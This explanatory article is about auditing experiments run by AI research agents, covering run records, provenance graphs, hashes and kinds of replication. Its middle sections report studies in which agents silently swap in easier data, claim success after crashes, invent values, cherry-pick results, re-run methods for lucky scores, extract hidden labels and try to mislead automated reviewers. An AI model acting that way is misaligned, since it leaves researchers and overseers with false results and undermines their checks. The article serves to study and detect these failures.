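# Making Agent-Run Experiments Auditable: Provenance, Tests and Independent Replication

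## What makes an agent-run experiment auditable?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it search the web, write and run code, and read the output before choosing its next step. Researchers now use agents to run machine learning experiments. In an agent-run experiment, the agent writes the code, runs it and reports the result, while a person sets the question or reads the outcome. An experiment usually contains many runs, each a single execution of the code with fixed settings. Roughly, the experiment is auditable if someone who took no part in it can check the result without redoing most of the work, though people disagree about what that requires.

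In the AI safety study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, for example, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten known failings of language models, including deception and giving in to users' mistaken beliefs. Five agents work on each failing in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent reads a survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, picks a training method and writes a short paper describing it before it has any results. Monitoring models read the code and approve or reject it. The agent then trains a small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and a separate program scores the trained model on test items that the agent never sees. The score and a snapshot of the code go to a shared forum, and the agent starts on its next idea.

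What reaches a human at the end is a bundle of files. Most people read only the report. Behind it there may be code, logs (the text that programs print as they run), training and test data, the trained model and a transcript of the agent's steps. Often much of this is missing. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, went through 24 runnable research systems and found that 83% came with released code, but only 38% with the seeds or execution traces that one needs to reproduce a run. (A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices.)

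### Cheap runs, scarce checking

Agents have lowered the cost of doing research more than the cost of checking it. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour in model fees, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. In the earlier project behind Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine agents did 800 hours of research for about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the cost of training models. In *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026), Barnes, an astronomer who built a whole research tool with coding agents, writes that agents produce thousands of lines of working code in minutes, but validating it can take days or weeks. This is one user's experience, not a measurement, but the figures from Chen and colleagues also suggest that checking is the more expensive part. Their winning method for a given failing is the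 best of roughly 150 scored methods. Five agents working the full 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees. Paying a researcher to spend an hour on each of the 150 methods would cost $22,500, and an hour is not long to understand an unfamiliar training method and its code.

Besides producing a large volume of work, agents are hard to hold accountable for it. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, points out that scientists have always relied on being able to question each other. A colleague who gives unreliable answers loses standing and perhaps a career. An agent will also answer questions, but its explanation may not match how it arrived at the result, and it has no reputation to lose. Mo also extrapolates that the gap between research output and the capacity to check it could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. That range is unreliable because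 it treats the length of task an agent can complete as a volume of research, and it holds human checking capacity constant even though Mo's own proposals aim to raise it. The gap still seems likely to grow, and Anthropic expects that the bottleneck in this kind of research could move from having ideas to evaluating them.

It is unclear whether AI reviewers could fill the gap. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI reviewers reliably rejected the agents' drafts and agreed with human experts on many of the weaknesses, which suggests that current models may find it easier to judge research than to produce it. But there were only two cases, and a reviewer that rejects every paper would also have rejected these drafts.

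### A definition, and a dispute about re-running

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) defines a research agent as auditable if independent reviewers can verify the correctness of its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them (E_verify ≪ E_generate). The reviewers may use the agent's outputs, the sources it cites and a structured provenance graph, which records where each result came from. Links run from sources through intermediate reasoning steps to each claim, and every link has a label such as "supports" or "contradicts". The graph can be used to compute measures such as provenance coverage, the share of claims with a complete path. The definition puts no number on "far less", and the paper, a perspective piece, reports no experiments on it.

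It is also strict, because a system fails if reviewers have to rerun its experiments or piece together its reasoning from logs. Rasheed and colleagues give the example of the AI Scientist, an automated research system from the company Sakana AI, which was asked to make the training of neural networks more energy-efficient. Its method improved accuracy but used 23% more computation and 18% more time, and the manuscript claimed improved efficiency anyway. Independent evaluators needed hours with the code and logs to work out what had happened. Rasheed and colleagues say this took nearly as much effort as doing the research.

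The argument fits the systems it mainly concerns, which search the literature and write reports. A claim in such a report rests on a passage in a source, so a reader who has the right passage can usually tell whether the claim is supported. An experimental number comes from a computation, and it can be wrong even when every link back to the file that contains it is intact.

A check that files agree with each other cannot detect an error that appears in all of them. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured this blind spot. Dong took 74 correct pieces of scientific code, packaged each with a log, a results file and a report, and planted an error in a copy of every package. In 49 copies the error made the files disagree, and in the other 25 the log, results and report all contained the same wrong value. An automatic check that traced each reported number to its source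 flagged all 49 inconsistent packages and none of the 25 consistent ones. Re-running the code avoids this blind spot, although it missed four errors because the correct output was so close to zero that the difference fell within the comparison's default tolerance. A language model that read the packages flagged 23 of the 25 consistent ones, mostly by working out the answer from the code, which is close to re-running it by hand. Dong's programs were small and the errors artificial, so the rates may not carry over to a real training experiment, but the blind spot should.

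Re-running has problems of its own. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) had an agent check 133 tables and figures from 36 conference papers. Of the 85 checks that did not succeed, 68 gave no reason to ask the authors for any action. Private data or an experiment too long for the audit's budget can stop a re-run even when nobody has made a mistake. Three of the 48 successful checks still called for clarification or repair. A script can "reproduce" a table by reading back numbers that the authors saved earlier.

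Much of the dispute goes away if only human effort counts. Rasheed and colleagues measure audit effort in minutes of an expert's time, and an automatic re-run uses few of those. *ReproBridge* (2026) has fresh agent sessions attempt 1,029 tasks from 36 machine-learning papers, with up to 24 hours for each paper. An auditing model then compares the executed code, the logs and the submitted values to find measurements that an agent copied or altered. This takes a lot of computing but fairly little reading by people. So it seems reasonable to keep the core of the definition and relax its last clause. An agent-run experiment would then be auditable when an outsider can check its claims with a small fraction of the human effort that the work would otherwise take. The check may include an automatic re-run if the records let a machine do it without hours of human repair.

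An auditable result is not necessarily correct. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into supported, drifted (the evidence contradicts the claim) and unverifiable (the records do not suffice to decide), and treats a smaller share of unverifiable claims as greater auditability. In one task, all 16 claims that the system InternAgent-1.5 made about its own implementation were unverifiable, so the audit did not show any of them to be wrong. For the paper's own system, 2 of 49 claims were unverifiable, but the difference warrants some caution because the researchers were comparing their own system with its rivals.

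### Four questions about one result

In an invented example, a researcher asks an agent to make a small language model less deceptive. An answer counts as deceptive if the model gives it under pressure but contradicts it when a user asks neutrally. The agent devises a new training method and applies it once. It reports that deceptive answers fell from 150 to 60 on 500 test items (30% to 12%), as labeled by a second language model, the judge. The agent hands over a report, code, logs and data, and concludes that the method makes models more honest.

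Luck in the draw of test items is a poor explanation for the drop. If one treats the two sets of answers as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(0.30 × 0.70/500 + 0.12 × 0.88/500), or about 2.5 percentage points, and the fall of 18 points is some seven times that. If the result misleads, the fault probably lies somewhere else. A checker can ask four things:

1. Did the run happen as reported?
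2. Does the code do what the report describes?
3. Does the finding hold when somebody repeats the experiment?
4. Does the finding support the conclusion?

The 12% might come from a run that crashed after 200 items, an earlier version of the method, or no run at all. Records that software makes while the agent works, and links from each number in the report to the run behind it, can help show whether the run happened as reported. A re-run can help too, as Dong's 25 consistent errors suggest.

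Now suppose the run was genuine, but the code drops evasive answers before computing the deception rate, although the report describes them as counting toward it. The logs are in order and the code did print 12%. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) warns of code that runs successfully but implements the wrong algorithm. Wang and colleagues found a real case in the records of AI-Scientist-v2, where a proposed add-on to an existing model had turned into a replacement for that model. Unit tests, which automatically check that code gives the known right answer on a chosen input, can expose such a mismatch in the metric. Data validation can expose problems in the data, for example by checking that the 500 test items are separate from the training items. Chen and colleagues use a monitoring model to compare each short paper with its code and reject the method if the two differ materially.

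The agent in the example trained the model only once. With another seed, the same method might bring the rate down to 25%, and reading the original files would not reveal that. A second agent can check for this by repeating the experiment, though the two agents may share the same blind spots.

Whether the finding supports the conclusion is the hardest of the four to check automatically. The trained model might reach 12% by refusing to answer half the questions, which most people would not count as honesty. Tests of the metric help here too, because code can compute a metric exactly as described and still measure the wrong thing. Sanity-check baselines also help. These are extra runs whose outcome the checker knows or can bound in advance. For example, if the judge is given the untrained model's answers again under the new model's name, it should still return about 30%. Beyond such checks,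 somebody has to use judgment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) includes judging an AI's alignment from experimental results among the tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. It also predicts that errors in automated alignment research will be harder to identify than errors in human work.

It helps to consider the questions separately, because a good answer to one is little evidence of a good answer to the others. The AI Scientist really ran its energy-efficiency experiment, for example, but its conclusion was false, as the experiment's own measurements showed. *rTaste* (2026) similarly instructs auditors of agent-run experiments to list every departure from the registered plan, then separately judge fidelity to the plan, the validity of the reported value and the value of the research. Nobody can do this by hand for 150 methods,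 so audit sampling, the choice of which results a human examines, matters for all four questions.

### Re-run, reimplementation and replication on new data

People mean at least three different things by repeating an experiment. One is a re-run, which executes the original code on the original data. For the deception result, that means using the agent's own training and evaluation scripts and the same 500 items. A re-run with the original seed mainly tests whether the reported run could have happened, while re-runs with new seeds also show how much the result depends on chance. Both repeat any mistakes in the code.

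A reimplementation runs new code, written from the description of the method, on the original data. Someone who reads in the report that evasive answers count as deceptive will write code that counts them, and will get a rate other than 12%. Reimplementation therefore helps check whether the code matches the report, as well as whether the finding holds. Because it reuses the original data, any flaw in the 500 items remains.

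Replication on new data tests the same claim with newly gathered or generated data, which here might be 500 items from a different source. This comes closest to testing whether the method makes models more honest, but a failure is harder to interpret because the new items may be more difficult.

Barnes arranges some of these steps on a six-level scale. At level 3, the original authors have regenerated their results from published instructions, ideally byte for byte. Level 5 requires a new analysis with a different AI agent, and level 6 adds public statements by independent researchers that they have done the same. Barnes says that a result can reach level 6 and still be false, because the observations may be corrupt or different agents may introduce identical bugs.

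Researchers use "reproducibility" and "replicability" inconsistently. The US National Academies currently define "reproducibility" as getting similar results from the same input data, while "replicability" allows for different data and methods. The Association for Computing Machinery revised its own definitions in August 2020 to agree with these, according to *Stability is Stable* (2023). Other definitions differ. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) uses "empirical replicability" for rewriting a method's code from scratch, while *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) uses "technical replicability" for getting the identical result from a re-run under identical conditions. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) compared definitions from six contexts and found them incompatible. Readers therefore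 can't tell much from a claim that a second agent "reproduced" the fall from 30% to 12% unless they know whose code it ran and on which items.

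## What goes wrong that the final report does not show?

The agent in the deception example reported a fall from 30% to 12%. Suppose it had tried 40 training methods and reported only the best, or had switched to an easier training set because the intended one would not load. Either fact would change how much a reader should trust the 12%, but the agent could omit both without writing anything false.

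These failures have different causes and call for different checks. An honest bug is a mistake that could have moved the result in either direction, such as a script that loads last week's file. In a silent substitution, the agent cannot run the planned experiment, so it runs an easier one and does not mention the change. In selective reporting, the numbers are real, but the agent chose which ones to report after seeing the results. Gaming the scorer means raising the score without improving what the score should measure. These labels describe what an agent did, not whether it meant to mislead anyone, which is usually harder to determine.

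### A task with a known ceiling

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) provides the most controlled evidence. It tests for four pitfalls in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a project from idea to finished paper. The pitfalls are choosing convenient benchmarks, leaking test data into training, misusing metrics and selecting results after the fact.

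Luo and colleagues invented a task, Symbolic Pattern Reasoning, because the language models inside these systems may have been trained on the answers to a public dataset. Each item is a string of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colors. A hidden rule labels each string as accepted or rejected by combining several conditions, for example that it contains exactly three triangles and that its fourth symbol is red. The agent has to train a model that predicts the label. Since the researchers write the rule and generate the data, they know how well a legitimate method can do.

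To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped the labels of 20% or 30% of the test items without telling the systems. A model that has learned the rule perfectly then scores about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score suggests that the agent trained on the test items. They found no case of this in 20 runs of each system.

Agent Laboratory did exceed the ceiling once, however, scoring 71% where the limit was 70%, and The AI Scientist v2 exceeded it five times, including three scores of 100%. The code showed that the agents had used only part of the supplied dataset or had generated a new one. Another Agent Laboratory run also used made-up data but scored 66%, below the ceiling. The reason given in its log was faster prototyping. Neither of the papers from these two Agent Laboratory runs disclosed the change of data, and some of the papers from The AI Scientist v2 didn't either.

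The finding that neither system peeked at test data is slightly weaker than it sounds. A ceiling exposes leakage only when it pushes a score past the ceiling, and seven of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored below 54% on a task where guessing gives 50%. Both systems also ran on language models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current agents, although the undisclosed changes of data still occur.

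### Silent substitutions and invented values

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, had an agent reproduce 30 well-known machine learning papers on limited hardware. The agent received a written contract that listed the datasets, baselines, metrics and essential components of each experiment. Even so, 17 of the 30 runs had at least one of five faults:

- In 16 runs the agent stopped before it had completed every required condition.
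- In 6 it changed the training or evaluation procedure.
- In 5 it left out or replaced a core part of the method or comparison.
- In 4 the experiment was so small or so altered that the original paper's conclusion reversed or weakened.
- In 2 it saved results under names that the checking software did not recognize.

In one agent run on PPO, an algorithm that learns by trial and error, the simulated environments for continuous control crashed and none of the nine planned runs finished. The agent still reported success at continuous control, based on results from CartPole, a simple balancing task with discrete moves. In another agent run, the agent was supposed to test DDIM, an image generator whose main advantage is being faster than the older DDPM, but it never ran DDPM.

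A substitution can make a method look worse than it is. PEGASUS is a text summarizer that performs well because of its pretraining. After a download failed, the agent trained the model from scratch on 50,000 examples, and it scored 32% below one competing summarizer and 55% below another. Someone who saw only those figures might conclude that the original paper was wrong.

Yu and colleagues trace many of these faults to limits on memory and time. An agent that runs out of graphics memory can process fewer images at once and keep the experiment much the same, or it can shrink each image from 256 to 64 pixels a side, which makes it a different experiment. Both changes clear the error, so an agent trying to get the program to finish has little reason to prefer processing fewer images at once.

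The counts are rough. Yu and colleagues sort faults into types partly by searching for phrases such as "from scratch", and they give two different accounts of a case where a system that should have answered questions from retrieved documents did something else. The two naming errors are clerical, and an incomplete experiment misleads only if the report presents it as complete. The individual cases seem more informative than the overall rate of 57%.

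In other cases, no experiment stands behind the number at all. DREAMS is a system of agents that runs materials simulations. Its early version failed in five recurring ways, according to the University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness*:

- It wrote down a final result that came from nowhere.
- It invented an input for a later step.
- It worked out a number in the language model's own text instead of using a tool.
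- It reported success when the tool had reported failure.
- It reused an earlier value that was no longer valid.

The page gives no figures for how often each problem occurs. Invented inputs and stale values seem the hardest to notice, because the reported number may come from a real simulation. If an agent invents a setting and runs the simulation with it, the log is authentic and the output file matches the report.

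People can also lose track of an experiment when no numbers are invented. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) describes how a person can approve a plan, only for a later edit to a configuration file to make the computer run something else. Storing a fingerprint of the plan in the report does not help if nothing ties the executed code to that plan. The plan may also leave open how to split the data, what to compare against or how many seeds to use. The agent then makes these choices after seeing results, which leads directly to selective reporting. The paper does not test how often either problem occurs.

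### Choosing after the results are in

Luo and colleagues examined three choices that a research system makes while producing a paper. To test how it chooses benchmarks, they built 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names and listed them in random order, each with the best score that earlier methods had supposedly reached. The system had to pick four. Across 1,000 runs, Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945, and in 82% of those it picked the first four on the list. Removing the earlier scores barely changed this (80%), so the pattern had little to do with which datasets looked easy.

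The AI Scientist v2 chose datasets from the easiest of five difficulty levels 47% of the time when it could see the scores, compared with 18% when it could not. A reader of the finished paper would see four datasets and a result, with no sign of the other 16 datasets.

The metric test used two equally sensible measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to items with many different shapes, the other to items with many different colors. Luo and colleagues corrupted labels so that one measure came out lower than the other, then checked which each system reported. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on which measure the instructions listed first. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that one in all 20 runs, even when it was the less favorable. When the color measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. It reported only the more favorable measure in the other three,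 but three runs are too few to show a pattern. The AI Scientist v2 used neither measure in 16 of 40 runs, substituting another such as the training loss. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but an arbitrary choice of metric can also hide a weak result from the reader.

The third choice is which experiment to report, and the evidence of bias in this choice is strong. Both systems produce several candidate experiments and have a language model pick the most promising. Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each of 20 projects, ranked so that the best in training was also the best on the test set. They then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. A system that ignores test scores should keep choosing the same candidate.

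| Share of 200 selections | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory picks the best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory picks the worst | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 picks the best in training and validation | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 picks the worst | 0% | 49% |

Picking the best method by test score inflates the result even if every number is correct. Suppose an agent tries 150 training methods on the deception problem and none of them has any effect. The true rate of deceptive answers stays at 30%, and on 500 test items the standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70/500), or about 2 percentage points. The lowest of 150 independent results is on average about 2.65 standard errors below the true rate, so the best method would appear to reduce deception to about 25%. If all the methods are tested on the same 500 items,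 their errors are partly correlated and the effect is smaller. Selection could not produce the 12% in the example, but it could produce an apparent five-point drop that many people would find worth reporting.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in the scores of their own winning methods. In further tests, they choose among the leading methods using a benchmark the agents never saw, then evaluate the chosen one with Petri, an automated audit that holds conversations with the model. They don't use the Petri score to select methods, so luck in the earlier rounds cannot inflate that score.

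### Gaming the scorer

Both of Anthropic's studies of automated alignment researchers gave agents a score to maximize. In the study from spring 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine agents a problem that stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A small, weak model labels the training data, and a larger model has to learn from those imperfect labels. The score is the performance gap recovered:

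PGR = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods to predict which of two chat answers people prefer, and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days.

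The agents also found ways to score well that were unrelated to learning from a weak teacher. Some exploited patterns in the data that gave away the right answer. Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest, or used the scoring service's replies to work out hidden labels. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones when the researchers patched the environment. Testing on data from a different source, the usual remedy, did not catch the giveaway patterns in the math and coding datasets because the new data had the same patterns. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the score.

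Wen and colleagues accept that the test set behind the 0.97 had in effect become a validation set, one that guides choices during development, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. Better evidence comes from applying the top method to two other kinds of task, with its settings retuned but its design fixed. It recovered 0.94 of the gap in math and 0.47 in coding, where the best human-tuned method recovered about half as much. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in math and made coding performance worse.

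A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system gave a gain of half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but according to the more detailed account by Wen and colleagues, it was a different method that scored 0.78 on the chat data. The trial therefore did not directly test the 0.97 method. It still shows that a high score on small models can fail to carry over to a larger one, though Wen and colleagues suspect that their simple way of reading out the larger model's preferences partly caused the weak result.

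In the August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues closed several of these routes by hiding the test items and having a monitoring model approve the code before each run. Another monitor then scanned all 1,601 trajectories (the full records of the agents' steps and reasoning), and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full. It confirmed cheating, including failed attempts, in 39 trajectories (2.4%), which the researchers excluded. In 26 of the 39, the agent re-ran an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In 10 it built training data to resemble the benchmark, and in 8 it tried to mislead the automated reviewer (some did more than one of these). None of these attempts became a reported method, and only one, a lucky re-run, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

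The re-runs resemble selective reporting, since each score was genuine. An outsider could hardly have detected a re-run from its paper, which was written before the results and describes the method correctly. The evidence was in the agents' reasoning, where one described re-running as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

The 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught, so the true rate could be higher. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to escape detection, and that an agent more intent on reward might tamper with the scoring or overfit the hidden data. The eight attempts to mislead the reviewer suggest this worry has some basis.

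A score can also rise for the wrong reason without any cheating. In a week-long run on a larger model, agents worked on ten failings at once. The highest-scoring submission got 48 for safety, compared with 22 for the eventual winner, partly because it refused more harmless requests. A separate check for excessive refusal rejected it, but in a report that gave only the safety score, it would have looked like the best method by far.

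### What logs and code add for a reviewer

Luo and colleagues also measured how well a reviewer can detect these four pitfalls. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects, half with the problem and half without. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well. It was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code.

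| Pitfall | Paper only: true positives | False positives | F1 | With logs and code: true positives | False positives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 0.61 | 87% | 42% | 0.76 |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 0.46 | 83% | 22% | 0.81 |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 0.45 | 76% | 29% | 0.74 |
| Selection after the fact | 32% | 25% | 0.41 | 67% | 27% | 0.69 |
| Overall | 47% | 44% | 0.48 | 78% | 30% | 0.75 |

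The true positive rate is the share of faulty projects that the judge flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of sound projects that it flagged by mistake. F1 combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + missed faults)

For leakage with logs and code, the judge flagged 83 of 100 faulty projects and 22 of 100 sound ones, which gives an F1 of 166/(166 + 22 + 17), or 0.81. F1 can mislead without the other two columns, because a judge that flagged every project would score 0.67 here, well above the 0.48 for reading papers and not far below the 0.75 for reading everything.

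False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in this balanced test. If 100 of 1,000 projects had a given fault, a judge with the same overall rates would catch 78 of the faulty projects but also flag 270 sound ones. More than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong, and a person would still have to separate the real faults from the false alarms.

The test may also overstate how well the judge detects errors. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the real projects, so Luo and colleagues planted many cases by hand, and for leakage they altered the logs to match. Errors that arise naturally may leave less evidence. On the other hand, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was a fairly small model even in 2025, and current models would probably do better with the same files. They seem less likely to do much better from the paper alone. AI reviewers found many weaknesses in the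 drafts from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, but even a skilled reviewer can't detect an experiment that the paper leaves out.

The comparison added logs and code at the same time, so it does not show how much either would help alone. This matters because far more research systems release code than execution traces. Ding and colleagues point out that an agent can leave behind the same files whether it reproduced a number or merely wrote plausible code.

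A more structured record may reduce false alarms. The University of Michigan team tested a judge that checks whether each value in a DREAMS report has a sensible origin in the recorded tool results. It approved 1 to 7 of 83 convincing fakes and flagged 1 to 10 of 62 legitimate cases, depending on which of five language models was used. The task is narrower than the one Luo and colleagues set, and the team tuned and scored the judge on the same cases. The work is unpublished and still in development.

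### Which check could reveal which failure

Most of the pairings below are inferences from how each failure arises, and only a few have a measured detection rate behind them.

| Kind | What went wrong | Record, test or baseline that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value | No run produced the reported number | Link from each number to a saved output |
| Invented value | The agent made up an input to a genuine run | Recorded source for every important setting |
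| Honest bug | The agent reused an out-of-date value | Time and code version for each result; re-run |
| Honest bug | The code does not compute what the report describes | Unit tests; reimplementation |
| Silent substitution | The agent used part of the data or generated its own | Count and fingerprint of the items loaded; a known ceiling on the score |
| Silent substitution | The agent replaced a core component or skipped pretraining | Log of the files loaded; an extra run with the component removed, which should score differently |
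| Silent substitution | A required comparison never ran or crashed | List of planned runs, checked against the log |
| Silent substitution | The experiment was too small to show the effect | Runs at two or more sizes |
| Selective reporting | The agent chose easy benchmarks | Record of all candidates; a run on a random selection |
| Selective reporting | The agent changed or dropped a metric | Plan with a date before the first result |
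| Selective reporting | The agent chose the best of many runs by test score | Log of every run; a fresh test set for one final use |
| Gaming the scorer | The agent re-ran one method until it got lucky | Log of submissions; new runs with fresh seeds |
| Gaming the scorer | The training data imitate the benchmark | Comparison of training data with test items; a hidden benchmark in another format |
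| Gaming the scorer | The method relies on patterns that give away the answer | A baseline that sees only the suspected pattern; an entirely new dataset |
| Gaming the scorer | The agent extracted hidden labels from the scoring service | Log of every query; test items that the service never scores for the agent |
| Gaming the scorer | The agent misled an automated reviewer | Transcript of the agent's steps; review of the code itself |

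## What has to be recorded while the agent works?

Somebody has to set up most of the records in that table before the experiment starts. A month later, a checker can still re-run the saved script that produced the 12%, but can't recover the agent's other attempts or the version of the judge that labeled the answers unless they were logged at the time.

### The contents of a run record

A run record documents what went into a run, what came out and how it ended. It relies heavily on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the contents of a file. SHA-256, a common method, always gives 64 characters, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash. For the deception experiment, a complete record would hold roughly the following:

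| Item | What to record | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Code version | Identifier of the saved snapshot, plus any unsaved edits | Read and re-run the exact code behind the 12% |
| Data | Hash and item count of every input file | Confirm that the run used the intended 500 test items |
| Software environment | Versions of libraries, operating system and hardware drivers | Rebuild the setup, or rule out a library update as the cause of a difference |
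| Settings | Every option, including defaults | Spot a shortened training run or a smaller model |
| Random seeds | The seed of each random step | Repeat the run, then try other seeds |
| Model versions | Exact name and date of use for the trained model, the judge and the agent | See whether the judge changed between the 30% and the 12% |
| Prompts | The full text sent to each model | See how the judge's instructions treat evasive answers |
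| Raw outputs | Every reply, before any filtering | Recount the labels, or relabel the replies with another judge |
| Cost | Model fees and computing hours per run | Compare the total with the provider's bill to look for missing runs |
| Failed and abandoned runs | Start time, last state and reason for stopping | Count the attempts behind the reported one |

The agent-run project in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) comes close to recording everything on this list. Its record includes each call to a language model with the request, response and cost, every input from a human, and a list of SHA-256 hashes. A single script regenerates the reported numbers, tables and figures without calling an AI model. Prompts deserve particular care because Ding and colleagues cite work in which trivial changes to a prompt's formatting changed scores by up to 76 points.

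A list of inputs and outputs does not explain why the agent took one path and not another. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) recommends recording the model version, the exact input, the parameters, the decision rule and the resulting action whenever a language model's answer decides the next step. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, point out that ordinary laboratory records contain actions and outputs but not the deliberation behind them. They kept every message between one scientist and a team of agents over three experiments, and found that about half of all decisions drew on another participant's input. They could also reconstruct who had proposed, approved or corrected a step, although a transcript contains only the reasons that an agent wrote down.

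Step-level records can also reveal differences between agents with similar results. The *OpenDiscoveryTrace* dataset records nine fields for each step of 558 agent trajectories, including tool calls, observations, errors and the agent's stated confidence. Three leading models succeeded on 84–89% of tasks, but one made 2.5 errors per trajectory and another 0.08. Language models did the judging, so the exact error counts should be read with some caution.

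Records of failed runs are the easiest to lose. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, and 20 of its 40 failures crash without leaving a record. Its success rate appears to be 75% (60 of 80) instead of 60%. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) keeps a record of every attempted trial for this reason. In *LoopTitan* (2026), a project that researchers and agents carried out together, the software creates each run's record before the run queues for a graphics processor, so even a run that crashes immediately has an entry. The 482 records from 36 days of work include 31 failed or killed runs. The project allows a run to be repeated only after an infrastructure failure, not because its result looks wrong.

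### Tracing the 12% back to its sources

Records are hard to use without knowing which file led to which. PROV, a standard the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, gives a common way to record this. *PROV-DM* defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to assess its quality or trustworthiness. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset or a chart. An activity happens over a period of time, uses entities and generates new ones. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity and can be a person, an organization or software, so the term is broader than "AI agent".

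W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. The provenance links the chart to the activity that drew it from figures grouped by region, and links those figures to an earlier activity that generated them from a government dataset and a list of regions. The blogger can therefore look for the error in the drawing, the grouping or the original data, and can see that a man named Derek did both the grouping and the drawing for a chart company.

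The same model gives this lineage for the 12%:

| Activity | Entities it used | Entity it generated |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Original model, training data, training code, settings, seed | Trained model |
| Answering | Trained model, 500 test items (each asked under pressure and neutrally), sampling settings | 1,000 raw replies |
| Judging | Raw replies, judge's prompt, judge model | 500 labels |
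| Scoring | Labels, scoring code | 60/500 = 12% |
| Writing | The 12%, the 30% from the untrained model | Report |

The AI agent is associated with every activity and acts on behalf of the researcher. A checker who doubts the number starts at the bottom of the graph and works upward. The 30% has its own branch, which starts with the untrained model and should pass through the same test items, judge's prompt, judge model and scoring code as the other branch. If the two branches used different versions of the judge, the fall of 18 points may partly reflect the judge. This kind of mismatch is easier to see in the graph than in a report.

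PROV predates language model agents and has no standard vocabulary for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds these as types of entity and activity. A programmer puts a one-line marker on each tool the agent may use, and software then records the tool's inputs and outputs whenever it runs. A wrapper around the language model records prompts and responses. A reader can trace the resulting graph in both directions, for example back to the input that led to a decision or forward to the later outputs that a bad decision affected. Souza and colleagues demonstrate the method on a metal 3D printing workflow, where an agent's choice for one layer feeds into the next, but they do not measure how many errors it helps people find.

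### When an upstream file changes

Agents edit files quickly and don't always say what they changed. Barnes describes a project in which a script in step 2 produces data for step 8. An agent later changes the script, and the researcher doesn't know that the step 8 result is out of date.

Hashes can reveal this if every activity stores the hashes of the files it used. Suppose the answering step recorded a hash beginning 3e7b for the test items. A week later the agent corrects 20 badly worded items, and the file's hash now begins c80d. The mismatch shows that the replies came from an earlier version. The labels, the 12% figure and the report come later in the graph, so they are stale too. The trained model is not, because training did not use that file. A program can make this comparison in seconds. Barnes's software, vaibify, checks file times and the links between steps every five seconds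 by default. File times are quicker to check than hashes, but copying a file can change its time without changing its contents.

A matching hash proves, for practical purposes, that a file has the same contents as when the hash was computed, but not that those contents were right. If an agent invents 500 labels and saves them with a hash, the hash will keep matching as long as nobody changes the file. Hashes would not expose Dong's 25 consistent errors either. A mismatch can also occur when nothing is wrong. One extra blank line changes the hash, and Barnes notes that multi-threading and processor settings can prevent a byte-for-byte repeat. A mismatch is a reason to re-run the later steps and check whether the number changes.

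### Why the agent should not write its own record

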